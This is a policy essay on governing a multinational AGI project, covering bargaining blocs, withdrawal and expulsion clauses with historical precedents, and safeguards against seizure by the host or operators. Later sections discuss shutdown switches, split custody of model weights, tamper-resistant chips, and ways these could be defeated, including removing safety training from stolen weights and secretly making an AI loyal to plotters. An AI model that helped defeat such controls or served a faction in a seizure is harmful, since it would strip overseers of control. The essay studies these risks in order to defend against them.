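Countries other than the United States would do better to negotiate together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can keep some technological independence. MacAskill recommends that a small group of democracies form a coalition first, agree terms with the United States, and then invite others. They could offer Washington money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival, as France, Germany, Spain and Britain did when they set up Airbus to compete with Boeing.

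Bean describes Pax Silica, by contrast, as a hub-and-spoke model in which partners sign a common declaration but make individual agreements with the United States. This is flexible and lets the United States ask each country for what it does best, but it also means that each country negotiates alone.

A bloc is also easy to break. Suppose each of MacAskill's eight other founders would get terms worth 3 units by signing alone and 5 if all eight held out together. The United States would concede 16 more units to the bloc than it would by dealing with each country separately. If it instead offered 7 to the Netherlands alone, it would concede only 4 more, and the Dutch would get 2 more than by holding out. If the others then gave up on holding out without Dutch chipmaking machines and signed for 3 each, the United States would concede 12 fewer units than it would to the full bloc.

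The other seven could match that offer by giving the Netherlands part of their gains, perhaps as a larger share of votes or a data centre. They would also need to make a binding agreement before the talks began that none would sign until all were ready. Security ties make this difficult. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand rely on American intelligence, and Japan and South Korea on American troops. The bloc might therefore hold together only if it asked for modest things, such as the founders' consent to treaty amendments. MacAskill similarly argues that even threats that are not very credible might persuade the United States to make such concessions if it still controls most decisions.

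Countries that expect to stay outside could bargain together too. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a precedent for MAGIC, and it also shows how outsiders can improve their terms. China and India did not sign at first, although the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In 1990 its members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both could have made enough of the chemicals to undo everyone else's cuts, whereas few countries could threaten to build frontier AI. The rest would have to bargain with what the project needs from them, such as minerals, electricity, sites for data centres and access for its inspectors.

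## What happens when a member leaves or is expelled?

Forethought's draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI" has no clause on withdrawal or expulsion. The default rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies most treaty law. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party can leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give a year's notice. Lawyers could dispute whether an AI treaty implies such a right. Removing a member is harder still. If one country seriously breaks a treaty, the others can end it with that country only by unanimous agreement, so a single ally could protect the offender.

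### Why the right to leave cuts both ways

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of leaving. People unhappy with a firm, party or state can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. In a joint AI project, a dominant member that still needs its partners' money and chips has a reason to listen to them if they are free to leave.

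Easy exit can also weaken complaints from within, because those who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Hirschman noticed this in Nigeria, where the railways' most demanding customers switched to lorries. The railways had little reason to improve, since the government would cover their losses. In his account, loyalty keeps people from leaving long enough for their complaints to have a chance of working.

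The same thing could happen in an AI project. Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, six of the nine founders must agree to a major decision, so four cautious allies can stop a hasty release. If one of them leaves in protest, six of the remaining eight must agree, and the other three cautious allies can still stop it. If a second leaves, only five of the remaining seven must agree, so the five founders who wanted the release can approve it if they also have two thirds of the weighted votes.

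Powerful members gain more from threatening to leave. In October 2018 the United States gave a year's notice that it would quit the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for delivering mail between countries, because it thought the rates for small parcels from China were too low. In September 2019, weeks before the notice ran out, the other members agreed to let the United States set its own rates, and it stayed. Its complaint had some merit and other countries shared it, but a small country with the same complaint would probably have waited much longer. Stone's explanation of American influence at the IMF also applies here. A state that can do well outside an organisation gets more from the members who want it to stay.

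Leaving can also be the first step of breakout, in which a member that has learned what it needs from the project builds frontier AI alone. A treaty that makes leaving easy protects small members against a dominant one, but it also makes breakout easier for any member with enough chips.

### What happened under real withdrawal clauses

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) barred members from leaving for the first seven years. Its present form lets a member give notice after that and leave at the end of the following financial year. According to CERN's *Yugoslavia quits*, Yugoslavia had struggled to pay its contributions and gave notice on 29 September 1961, seven years to the day after the Convention took effect. It planned to leave at the end of that year.

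Spain tried to negotiate lower contributions before it left CERN. CERN's *Spain quits* records that Spain's contributions for 1964, 1965 and 1966 were reduced by 50, 35 and 20 per cent at its government's request. When Spain asked for a further 35 per cent reduction from 1967, the finance committee refused. Spain gave notice in 1968, then asked the Council to suspend the notice while it reconsidered. In June 1969 it wrote that it had found no solution and that its membership had therefore ended the previous December. Under the present wording of the withdrawal rule, Yugoslavia would have had to stay until the end of 1962 and Spain until the end of 1969. Perhaps the older wording was looser, or perhaps nobody saw any point in making them stay. Spain rejoined in 1983.

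CERN did not need strict exit rules because it publishes its results and a departing country cannot take the accelerator. It has no rule for refunding members that leave, and if it is dissolved, only the current members will share any surplus. Intelsat let members leave on three months' notice, though they still owed their share of contracts it had already signed. Its satellites stayed in orbit under the remaining members' control, so short notice did the others little harm.

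The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons also requires only three months' notice, although a country that leaves it may be about to build a bomb. A party can withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". Nielsen and Simpson (2004) explain that the negotiators took this wording from an earlier treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and added requirements that the departing state also notify the UN Security Council and describe the events. The state still judges for itself whether the events are serious enough.

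North Korea used the NPT's withdrawal clause twice. In 1993 it gave notice, then suspended the notice just before it took effect, and RFE/RL reports that it then won American concessions on energy supplies. In December 2002, after the United States and its partners stopped sending fuel oil, North Korea removed international inspectors' cameras and seals from its Yongbyon nuclear complex and expelled the inspectors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Today Marks 20 Years Since North Korea's NPT Withdrawal* (2023).

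On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, it argued that it had already used all but one day of the three-month notice period in the 1990s. Most governments held that the full three months applied and that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, notes that the Security Council considered the case only on 9 April. The centre thought forceful action highly unlikely in any case. North Korea had restarted its reactor in February, during the notice period, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

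A longer notice period might not have changed much. North Korea expelled the inspectors before it gave notice, and its nuclear programme began with Soviet help in the 1950s, before it joined the treaty in 1985, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. But the episode shows how little other governments may do with three months' notice, even when they know what the departing state intends.

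Britain's departure from the European Union was slower and more orderly. It left Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, along with the EU on 31 January 2020, almost three years after giving notice, and the old rules applied for another eleven months. Britain needed that time to expand its own inspectorate and make new agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United States, Canada and Australia, because Euratom's inspectors had checked its civil nuclear material and Euratom's agreements with other countries had covered much of its nuclear trade. Euratom was also the legal owner of the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use in Britain, so the withdrawal agreement had to end that ownership.

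The two sides also argued over Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, which has an encrypted signal for governments and armed forces. Britain had paid roughly £1.2 billion towards Galileo, and a British firm had built navigation equipment for its satellites. The EU ruled that a non-member could not have full access to the encrypted signal, and that its companies could not work on the most sensitive parts. EU officials pointed out that Britain had helped to write those rules. Britain set aside £92 million to study building its own system, then dropped the plan in 2020.

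The EU could shut Britain out of Galileo's encrypted signal because it controls the encryption keys. A joint AI project could do the same to a former member that had only used its models over the internet. If the former member had a copy of the weights, the project could not cut off its access this way.

### Expelling a member

In July 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the group of countries building the F-35 fighter, days after Turkey began to receive Russian S-400 air defence missiles. The United States feared that operating the two together would help Russia learn how to detect the aircraft. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion, and its companies made more than 900 parts. The United States kept the jets it had built for Turkey and sent the Turkish pilots home. Moving the work to other suppliers took several years and cost the United States more than $500 million, and Turkish firms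 kept delivering parts during the move. The other eight partners later signed a new agreement without Turkey.

Turkey's expulsion from the F-35 program worked because the United States had the aircraft, the software and most of the money. Turkey could not have expelled the United States. Turkish engineers kept what they had learned. Turkey's own fighter, the Kaan, first flew in February 2024, though it is hard to tell how much the F-35 work contributed to it.

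CERN took longer to break with Russia, which was an observer but never a member. Russian institutes took part under a five-year agreement that renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status. In June, in CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), the Council declared that it intended to let the agreement expire. The decision needed the votes of two thirds of all member states. Cooperation ended on 30 November 2024, 33 months after the invasion.

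CERN used the delay to limit the damage. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 scientists could stay at CERN because they found posts at institutes elsewhere, and that the laboratory gave priority to people essential to running the accelerator and experiments. About 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. Other people learned the jobs of those who were leaving. CERN and its partners also had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for the experiments, plus equipment worth 50 million francs for upgrades. The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted When Europe Lab CERN Cuts* (2024) puts Russia's share of the experiments' annual operating costs at about 4.5 per cent.

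CERN's break with Russia was incomplete because it kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation with 16 member countries at Dubna, near Moscow. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of the CERN experiments, told Physics Today that nearly 80 per cent of the institute's budget and 93 per cent of its employees come from Russia. CERN barred new joint projects with the institute but let existing ones continue, which some physicists defended as a way to preserve ties. In an AI project, an expelled country could similarly keep its access through a company or research body in which it had a large stake, so an expulsion rule has to cover these too.

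Before expelling a member, an AI project could suspend the member's votes, its access to new models and its staff's access to sensitive work while inspectors investigated. At CERN, a member loses its vote if its unpaid contributions exceed what it owes for the current and previous years combined. Suspension is easier to reverse than expulsion, so governments may be more willing to use it. It would also help in a case like Turkey's, where the member has done something its partners dislike without breaking a project rule.

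### What a leaver cannot hand back

Between 1972 and 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium that enriches uranium with centrifuges. Part of his job was to translate technical documents. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts, and later led a programme that could produce uranium for bombs by the 1980s. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secrets, but an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later on a procedural point.

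Pakistan obtained Urenco's centrifuge designs through one employee with broad access, A. Q. Khan, although Pakistan was not a member and no member had left. A government that sent its own scientists to a joint AI project for years and then withdrew them all at once would gain far more than Khan did. Pakistan still had to spend years building centrifuges, whereas someone with stolen model weights and enough chips could run the model the same day.

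Money is easier to return, but the project may refuse to do so. Eurodif was another enrichment consortium, based in France. Sweden left it in 1974, and Iran acquired a 10 per cent indirect stake the following year. Iran also lent $1 billion towards the plant in return for a right to part of the uranium. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled its contracts and demanded its money back. France settled the dispute only in 1991, by repaying the loan with interest. Iran kept its stake but never received any enriched uranium, and its officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that they need to enrich uranium at home.

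Pakistan came away with knowledge it had no right to, and Iran never received a product it was entitled to. The remaining members of an AI project would be tempted to deny a departing member what it was owed, as France did with Iran. That would save money, but it would also encourage other countries to build their own AI rather than buy into someone else's.

### What a drafter has to decide

The right notice period depends on how fast a departing member could build a dangerous AI system. The draft treaty's training limit is 10²⁷ floating-point operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ of these a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a country with 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in about 290 days, and one with a million would reach it in about 29. Three months' notice might be enough for most members, but not for the one or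 two that could build a dangerous system sooner.

A year's notice would be safer, as long as inspections and training limits stayed in force throughout, and the other members should have to meet as soon as notice is given. The agreement on the European Economic Area, which links the EU's market with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, offers a model. Article 127 (*Part IX General and Final Provisions*) requires a party to give at least 12 months' notice and the others to immediately call a conference to work out what needs to change. Such a rule would have prevented what happened with North Korea, when the first discussion took place on the last day.

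The treaty should also keep some duties binding after a member leaves. Lexploria's *Article 58 Denunciation* reproduces the exit clause of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets states leave after five years with six months' notice but holds them responsible for anything they did before their exit took effect. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022, and Russia ceased to be a party to the convention six months later. The court in Strasbourg kept ruling on Russia's earlier acts, but Russia ignored the judgments.

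A departing member's duties need a means of enforcement, such as control over the supply of chips. Some nuclear inspection agreements cover a particular facility rather than everything in a country, and leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not end them. North Korea signed one in 1977 for two research facilities. An AI treaty could copy this by attaching inspection rights to each batch of chips that members buy through the project, for as long as the chips work.

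The other members can require a departing member to delete the model weights, but nobody can prove that no copy remains. Logs can record who opened a file, and inspectors can watch a government wipe its disks, but a single undeclared copy would make the deletion pointless. It is much better if no member ever holds a complete copy, which is why Forethought's plan would divide the encrypted weights among the founders.

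Staff are a harder problem, because a treaty that stopped scientists from going home would be cruel and, in most democracies, illegal. The project could stop giving the departing member's nationals new secrets from the day of the notice, bind all staff to secrecy for some years, and offer the most knowledgeable a permanent job and residence elsewhere, as colleagues at CERN did informally for Russian scientists. Some would still go home, and some might break secrecy rules, as Khan did, so these measures would at best slow the spread of knowledge.

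Britain's departure from the European Investment Bank is a useful precedent for refunds. The bank agreed to return, over twelve years, the €3.5 billion of capital that Britain had paid in, but no share of its retained profits. Britain also remained liable for part of any losses on loans made before it left. An AI project could do the same, and withhold instalments if the leaver broke the training limit. If it instead paid out the current value of a member's share, members might leave after a successful model just to collect the gain.

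A leaver's shares must also be transferred or cancelled, and either can shift control. If the United States bought the eight other founders' combined 15 points, it would hold 67 of 100, enough to reach two thirds alone. Cancelling shares is little better, because it raises every remaining member's percentage, including the largest member's. The treaty should require a leaver's shares to be offered to the smaller members first, and to the largest only if none of them wants the shares.

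CERN's rules would be a poor guide if the host state left an AI project. They make the country where CERN has its seat responsible for winding up the organization, which is reasonable for buildings and magnets. The same rule would put the government that had just left in charge of the project's chips and perhaps its model weights. The treaty should name a liquidator from another country and require the host state to let the project remove its data before the host's withdrawal takes effect.

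### If New Zealand leaves

New Zealand might elect a government that wants nothing to do with AGI. A stake proportional to the country's economy, about 0.2 per cent, would have cost it about $2 billion of a $1 trillion training run. The project could repay that over several years with almost no effect on its budget.

If New Zealand left, it would have few of the chips it would need for a breakout, and under the draft only members may buy more. If it kept to the training limit, it would presumably become a non-member in good standing. The project would have to replace New Zealand's part of the key to the weights, and the founders' consent rule would change from six of nine to six of eight.

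If New Zealand left, the main risk would be that one of its scientists takes what they know to a richer country. Its departure might also alarm other members, particularly if the government explained why in public. Hirschman later came to think that exit can strengthen voice, as in East Germany in 1989, when the sight of thousands leaving for the West helped move those who stayed to protest. A clause requiring leavers to state their reasons to all members, like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would burden members little and might help the project avoid a mistake.

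### If the United States leaves

If the United States left, it would take 52 per cent of the funding, the half of the project's computing power that the draft places on US territory, and probably the company that builds the models. It would not have the weights if the encryption held, but its engineers would know how to train a replacement, and American companies own far more chips outside the project.

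If the United States left, the remaining members would have to find another $520 billion for a trillion-dollar training run. The balance of votes would also shift in a way none of them intended. If everyone with equity can vote, the other founders and the countries in good standing could not pass anything important without votes from the buyers of the 23 points on sale. If China had bought them all, it would hold 23 of the 48 remaining points and could veto important decisions. An American government would surely point this out when threatening to leave.

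That threat grows stronger as the project succeeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the project is worth 100 to its members and the United States gets 52 of that. Early on, the United States could get only 45 by building AI alone, so it gains by staying. Later, when its engineers know how to build the model, it could get 70 alone, while its partners would fall from 48 to 15 without it. It could then demand at least 18 more to stay, and its partners would be better off conceding anything less than 33 than letting it leave. This shift in bargaining power is why allies worry about any promise of better terms later.

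The remedy is to penalize leaving for the member most able to do it. With a penalty of 20, the United States would get 50 by leaving and 52 by staying, so its threat to leave would carry little weight. The other partners would need to control the penalty themselves. It could be American money held in an account outside the country, or a promise by the Netherlands and Japan to stop supplying and servicing chipmaking equipment if a member leaves and breaks the training limit. Writing that promise into national law in advance would make it more believable, but carrying it out would also hurt Dutch and Japanese companies, and it would matter less once the United States had enough chips. The penalty should rise with a member's ability to build frontier AI, because the same penalty on New Zealand would only trap a country that threatens nobody.

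There is a case for not making withdrawal too difficult, because a government determined to leave may seize whatever is on its territory if it has no acceptable legal way out. The treaty could instead let both the departing member and the remaining members keep the last model the project released for general use, and require them to delete any newer models under joint supervision. Each side would then have a working defence against hostile AI. They would also probably start to race each other, and the United States would begin with more chips.

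## What could stop the host country or the operators from seizing the project?

A vote by the members cannot stop the host government from sending soldiers into the data centre. The host would be most tempted to seize the project if its AI were far ahead, as supporters hope, because the host would gain a system that no other country could match. If the AI were only slightly better than what companies sell, the host would gain little and lose its partners. The companies and staff who run the machines face a similar temptation, and they could act before any board met.

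### Strategic balance in 1946

Planners first worked on this problem for atomic energy. In January 1946 the US State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would run the world's uranium mines and own every plant that could make bomb material, while countries ran safer reactors under licence.

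The consultants accepted that the Authority could not defend a plant against the host country's army, and thought that a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". Under its charter, the Authority would instead spread its plants and stockpiles to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. If one country seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have similar plants on theirs, so the seizure would not necessarily put them at a disadvantage. It would also warn everyone of the country's intentions. The Authority would also keep stockpiles small and, where practicable, in a form unsuitable for weapons.

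Bernard Baruch took most of this plan to the United Nations, adding a demand that no country be able to veto its own punishment, but the plan never took effect. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. By mid-1946 the American government had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda, and the Soviet Union was also interested in propaganda. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

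The failure is therefore weak evidence about strategic balance, but it shows a problem with timing. The Authority would have taken over in stages, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured Americans that their country would keep its plants throughout the transition and would still be ahead if the plan broke down. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb programme, records the Soviet complaint that the United States could meanwhile use its monopoly to coerce other countries.

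Allies joining an American-led AI project would give up their own largest training runs at the start, while data centres on their territory might take years to build. Forethought's draft treaty sets no date for those data centres. A clause could forbid the project from training its most capable models until the sites outside the United States were working.

Data centres resemble nuclear plants in being large, expensive and slow to build. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can strike back after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious plateau. A country with half its rival's computing power might fall further behind every month, even though it could deter that rival with half as many bombs.

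Model weights also differ from uranium in that anyone who has them can copy them. This makes a seizure more dangerous, since the host could run the model at many sites at once, but it gives the other members an easy defence. If they could unlock their own copy of the weights, they would lose only computing power if the host seized its copy.

### Splitting the data centres

Forethought's plan puts half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The American share is meant to win Washington's support, and Forethought expects electricity there to be cheaper and its supply easier to expand. The draft treaty lets the other half go to a "Founding Member country or countries", so a single ally could host that entire half.

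Suppose the whole project could train a model in 100 days. If the United States seized its half, it would need 200 days to train the next one, and so would the eight allies if they pooled theirs. If the allies held equal shares of their half and each worked alone, each would need 1,600 days. The balance therefore holds only while the allies stay together. This calculation also leaves out the chips that American companies own outside the project. If those equaled half of the project's total, the United States could still train the model in 100 days.

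A fair division of computing power would count all the chips that a host could commandeer, so much less than half of the project's own computing power would be in the United States. The US government would probably refuse. A weaker version would still make seizure less attractive, because the allies could keep running the latest model for their own defence, which requires far less computing power than training a new one.

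Splitting the data centres has other drawbacks. Each site that runs the model is another place from which someone could steal it. Training is also harder to divide than everyday use, because the chips in a large run exchange data constantly and long distances slow that exchange. The project might end up training its best models at one American site and using the allied sites to run older ones. The treaty should therefore measure the balance of computing power by capacity to train the newest model, as well as by total chips.

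### Shutdown switches

In Forethought's plan, the leaders of every founding country have access to switches that can shut down the data centres, in case the United States takes full control of the sites after the project has created AGI.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) also proposes a "kill switch" for the MAGIC consortium, though it is meant for an AI that becomes dangerous rather than a host that seizes the project. Officials would watch for signs of danger, raise an alarm, and halt the model's training or use. They would hold regular drills to measure how long this takes. Drills for a seizure would be just as useful, because founders cannot rely on a switch they have never tested.

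The chips could be designed to run only while they kept receiving fresh approval from the founders, and to stop when it ran out. This would be safer than a remote off switch, because a host that controls the building also controls its connections and could block the "off" command. If each approval lasted a day, the host could use the seized chips for at most a day before it had to defeat the lock. However, a short limit would make accidental shutdowns more likely, for instance when a cable broke.

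The locks on nuclear weapons that the United States keeps in allied countries are a precedent. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks on the weapons stationed with NATO forces, so that nobody could use them without a code. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the Turkish authorities cut the outside power supply to İncirlik air base, where independent experts believed that the United States stored about fifty nuclear bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander. Nobody is known to have tried to take the bombs, and the locks would have made them hard to use. A lock on an AI data centre has to do more, because the host could spend months trying to break it and would gain much more if it succeeded.

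The switches would also let any founder threaten to shut down AI that other countries' hospitals, power grids and defences depended on. A thief who obtained one government's access could do the same. If each of the nine founders had an independent 5 per cent chance each year of misusing its switch, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent. If a shutdown needed three founders, the chance that at least three would misuse their switches in the same year would be under 1 per cent.

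If three founders must agree to stop a site, a real seizure is harder to block, because three of the host's eight partners must be willing to anger it. The treaty could instead let any one founder stop a site for a day and require three to keep it closed longer. A founder that stopped a site without good reason could lose that right for a year.

Separating the chips that train new models from those that provide everyday services would also help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, suggests that governments might accept a veto over all AI research chips if the veto did not cover the others. But some of the service chips would be running the newest model, and the host could keep using them after a seizure.

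### Dividing the key to the weights

Forethought would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part of them, so that two thirds of the founders, or six of nine, would have to agree to unlock the model. This is split custody on a *k*-of-*n* rule, in which any *k* of the *n* members holding parts can unlock the weights together.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a key among several holders. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 4*x*, and gives each country one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two countries can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One country alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Requiring three countries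 takes a curve that three points determine, and the same method extends up to six. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which fewer points than the required number reveal nothing about the key.

The choice of *k* involves a trade-off. As with votes, the more countries it takes to unlock the weights, the fewer it takes to keep them locked:

| Rule | Founders needed to unlock the weights | Founders able to keep them locked |
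|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

Under the six-of-nine rule, the United States would need five allies to unlock the weights, so the five founders in the Five Eyes could not do it by themselves. Any six of the eight allies could unlock the weights without the United States, because its veto over major decisions does not cover the key. If the United States seized the American data centres, the allies could then run the model on their own. Washington might object that they could also do this if it had seized nothing.

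Split custody protects stored weights better than weights in use. Computers must unlock the weights to run the model, so a complete, usable copy exists inside the machines wherever the project runs it. Such a copy also exists during training, which creates new weights before anyone can divide the key to them. Unless the chips keep the unlocked copy out of reach of whoever controls the building, the host could take it without anyone's permission. Forethought proposes split custody only "if technically feasible".

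Dividing the key would also delay recovery, because six governments would have to act before the project could restore a model after a fire or a cyberattack. Four slow or hostile governments could prevent it. When a founder left, the project would need a new key and would have to destroy every copy of the weights that the old key could unlock.

Forethought's plan includes the divided key and the shutdown switches, but its draft treaty omits both. If governments signed the draft, an ordinary vote might decide whether the project has them at all, and the United States would win that vote.

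### Chips that accept only agreed rules

The switches and the divided key both need chips that stay under the founders' control even if someone else holds the building. Aarne and Petrie describe a design in which a second processor monitors each AI chip. This processor would accept new rules only if the right governments had signed them, so a host that seized the chips could not simply rewrite the rules. It would also disable the chip if someone tampered with it.

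In the version that Aarne and Petrie consider simplest, a few named powers must all sign each update, which would expire after, say, three months so that nobody could keep running old rules indefinitely. A single power could then pressure the others by refusing to sign, which would be most dangerous if it had already found a way around the rules on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

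In a joint project, a *k*-of-*n* vote would protect the partners better than named approvers would. Suppose the United States was a named approver, seized some of the project's chips and found a way to remove their limits. The old limits would still apply to the allies' chips, and the United States could refuse to sign their release. If any six of nine founders could change the rules, the allies could release their own chips without its signature. The treaty would then also need a way to stop six founders from disabling the data centres of a member that had done nothing wrong.

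Countries that distrust each other must all be able to trust the design. Two blocs could each make a checking processor, with the chip working only when both processors give the same result. Another option is for each bloc to design the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips, which gives each a reason to make the casing strong.

Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of chips. If they examined one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of a thousand compromised chips. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a model might require compromising only one device, which the same sample would have a 0.1 per cent chance of catching. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing secret training, which needs many chips, than theft of the weights.

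This system does not exist yet. Aarne and Petrie think existing security chips probably have important weaknesses, and that even a mature design would need inspections to deter tampering. They also say a shared project would not directly need the technology, since its members would have no reason to hide their work from each other, but that is true only while the project stays shared.

### Separating the operators from the board

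Intelsat separated ownership, management and construction. The organisation owned the satellites, and a committee of its members governed it. According to Forethought, Comsat managed the system and used competitive contracts to hire other companies to build it. Intelsat could therefore replace its manager without losing its satellites, and it replaced Comsat under the permanent agreement.

The separation was incomplete, because Comsat's seat on that committee let it help judge its own work. Comsat had also ordered the first satellite before governments signed the interim agreement. An AI project should choose its contractor before the contractor makes any important technical choices.

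The project should also be able to change contractors quickly. Comsat's handover took about six years, and the board would have little leverage over an AI company it could not replace for that long. The project needs to own the models and other intellectual property, as Forethought's draft provides, but it would also need a complete working copy of the training software and records, and a second team that had practised using them.

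Forethought allows for "one or more companies" and gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. If one trained the model, another tested it and a third ran the data centres, plotters inside one company would have to get past the other two. This would make it harder to secretly make the AI loyal to the director, as in the coup that Davidson and colleagues imagine. But more people would know the project's secrets, and companies competing for the next contract might withhold information from each other.

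Using several companies gives little protection against seizure by the host government if all of them are under its jurisdiction. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent is American, as are OpenAI and Anthropic. At least one contractor with the power to stop a release should be subject to the law of another founding country.

Under the draft treaty, the members would also set constraints on the model specification, which should prevent the AI from being "loyal to any single country or any single person". The wording does not cover loyalty to a company or to a small group of countries. The United States can also settle ordinary decisions alone, so an AI that obeyed the project's ordinary decisions would in practice obey the United States without breaking the treaty.

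A better specification would list the kinds of order that need the founders' consent and require the AI to refuse them without it. The founders could prove their consent with a digital signature that takes six of them to produce, using the same kind of mathematics as the divided key. Operators could then not use the project's official model to write software for a seizure, for example. This assumes that training makes the AI follow the specification, which nobody can yet guarantee, and that the operators have not tampered with the part that checks signatures. The consent requirement could also make the AI refuse a proper order when governments were slow to sign.

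The loyalty rule is a much weaker limit once someone has stolen the weights. The draft requires the project's models to be secure, which includes that nobody could realistically alter them to make them unsafe. But researchers have repeatedly removed the safety training from models whose weights they had, often at little cost. A host that took the weights could probably train out the loyalty rule too.

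### If the host state refuses anyway

Forethought's study of Intelsat leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments once one of them had a decisive strategic advantage. A host government would have to decide whether a seizure was worth the risk, and Aarne and Petrie offer a rough model of a similar choice, in which one of two blocs considers breaking an AI agreement. Let staying in the agreement be worth 1, and let *w* be the value of winning the race that would follow a breach. Let *p* be the chance of winning that race and *d* the chance that it ends in catastrophe for everyone. If losing is worth nothing, breaking the agreement does not pay as long as

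*w*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1

With *w* at 1.5 and *d* at 10 per cent, *p* must be below 74 per cent for keeping the agreement to be worth more than breaking it. Safeguards against seizure work by lowering *p*, the host's chance of winning. A host that took the only usable copy of the weights might be almost certain to win, which would make seizing worth about 1.35, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. If the allies had their own copy and half of the chips, *p* might be 60 per cent and seizing would be worth only 0.81. But if the host valued winning at 2 instead of 1.5, seizing would be worth 1.08, and the host would be tempted despite the safeguards. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that losing to a rival is probably less bad than a catastrophe, which makes breaking an agreement more attractive than the model implies.

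Governments have seized internationally owned assets before. In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, which was based in Paris and whose largest shareholder was the British government. Most of the company's foreign pilots walked out that September, but Egyptian pilots and new recruits kept ships moving through the canal. Britain, France and Israel then invaded, but withdrew largely because of American pressure. Egypt kept the canal and later compensated the shareholders.

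An AI project could not count on a walkout by foreign engineers either, especially if AI could do much of their work. Having staff from several countries at every site would still be worthwhile, because they would notice a seizure and could warn their governments. But no outside power could press the United States the way it pressed Britain.

The allies' main remaining leverage is over chips, because no country has a complete supply chain for the most advanced ones, as Aarne and Petrie point out. But the host could keep using the chips it already had during an embargo. If its stock would otherwise have doubled every year, after four months it would still have almost four fifths of the chips it had expected to have by then, and after a year it would have half. The embargo would therefore come too late if the seized AI could give the host a decisive advantage within four months.

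Suppliers could do more by influencing where chips go. They could supply the allied data centres first and deliver to the host in instalments, each depending on successful tests of the switches and the divided key. Taiwan would have to cooperate, but it relies on the United States for protection against China. The host is also working to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. At Washington's urging, TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, has been building advanced factories in Arizona, and each one that opens reduces the allies' ability to withhold chips.

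## How can a secret project be held to account?

Votes, divided keys and shutdown switches can prevent abuses. Somebody also has to find out what the project did and hold those responsible to account. Secrecy makes this harder, because parliaments and voters cannot object to decisions they don't know about. But the project cannot publish its model weights, and some of its findings would be almost as dangerous to publish, such as the exact instructions that led a model to design a new pathogen.

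*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability in a way that makes its conflict with secrecy look more manageable. Some people must have a recognised right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they met them, and to impose sanctions if they did not. A parliament can do all of this without seeing any model weights, but it needs to know which rule applied to a training run, who approved the run and what the safety tests found.

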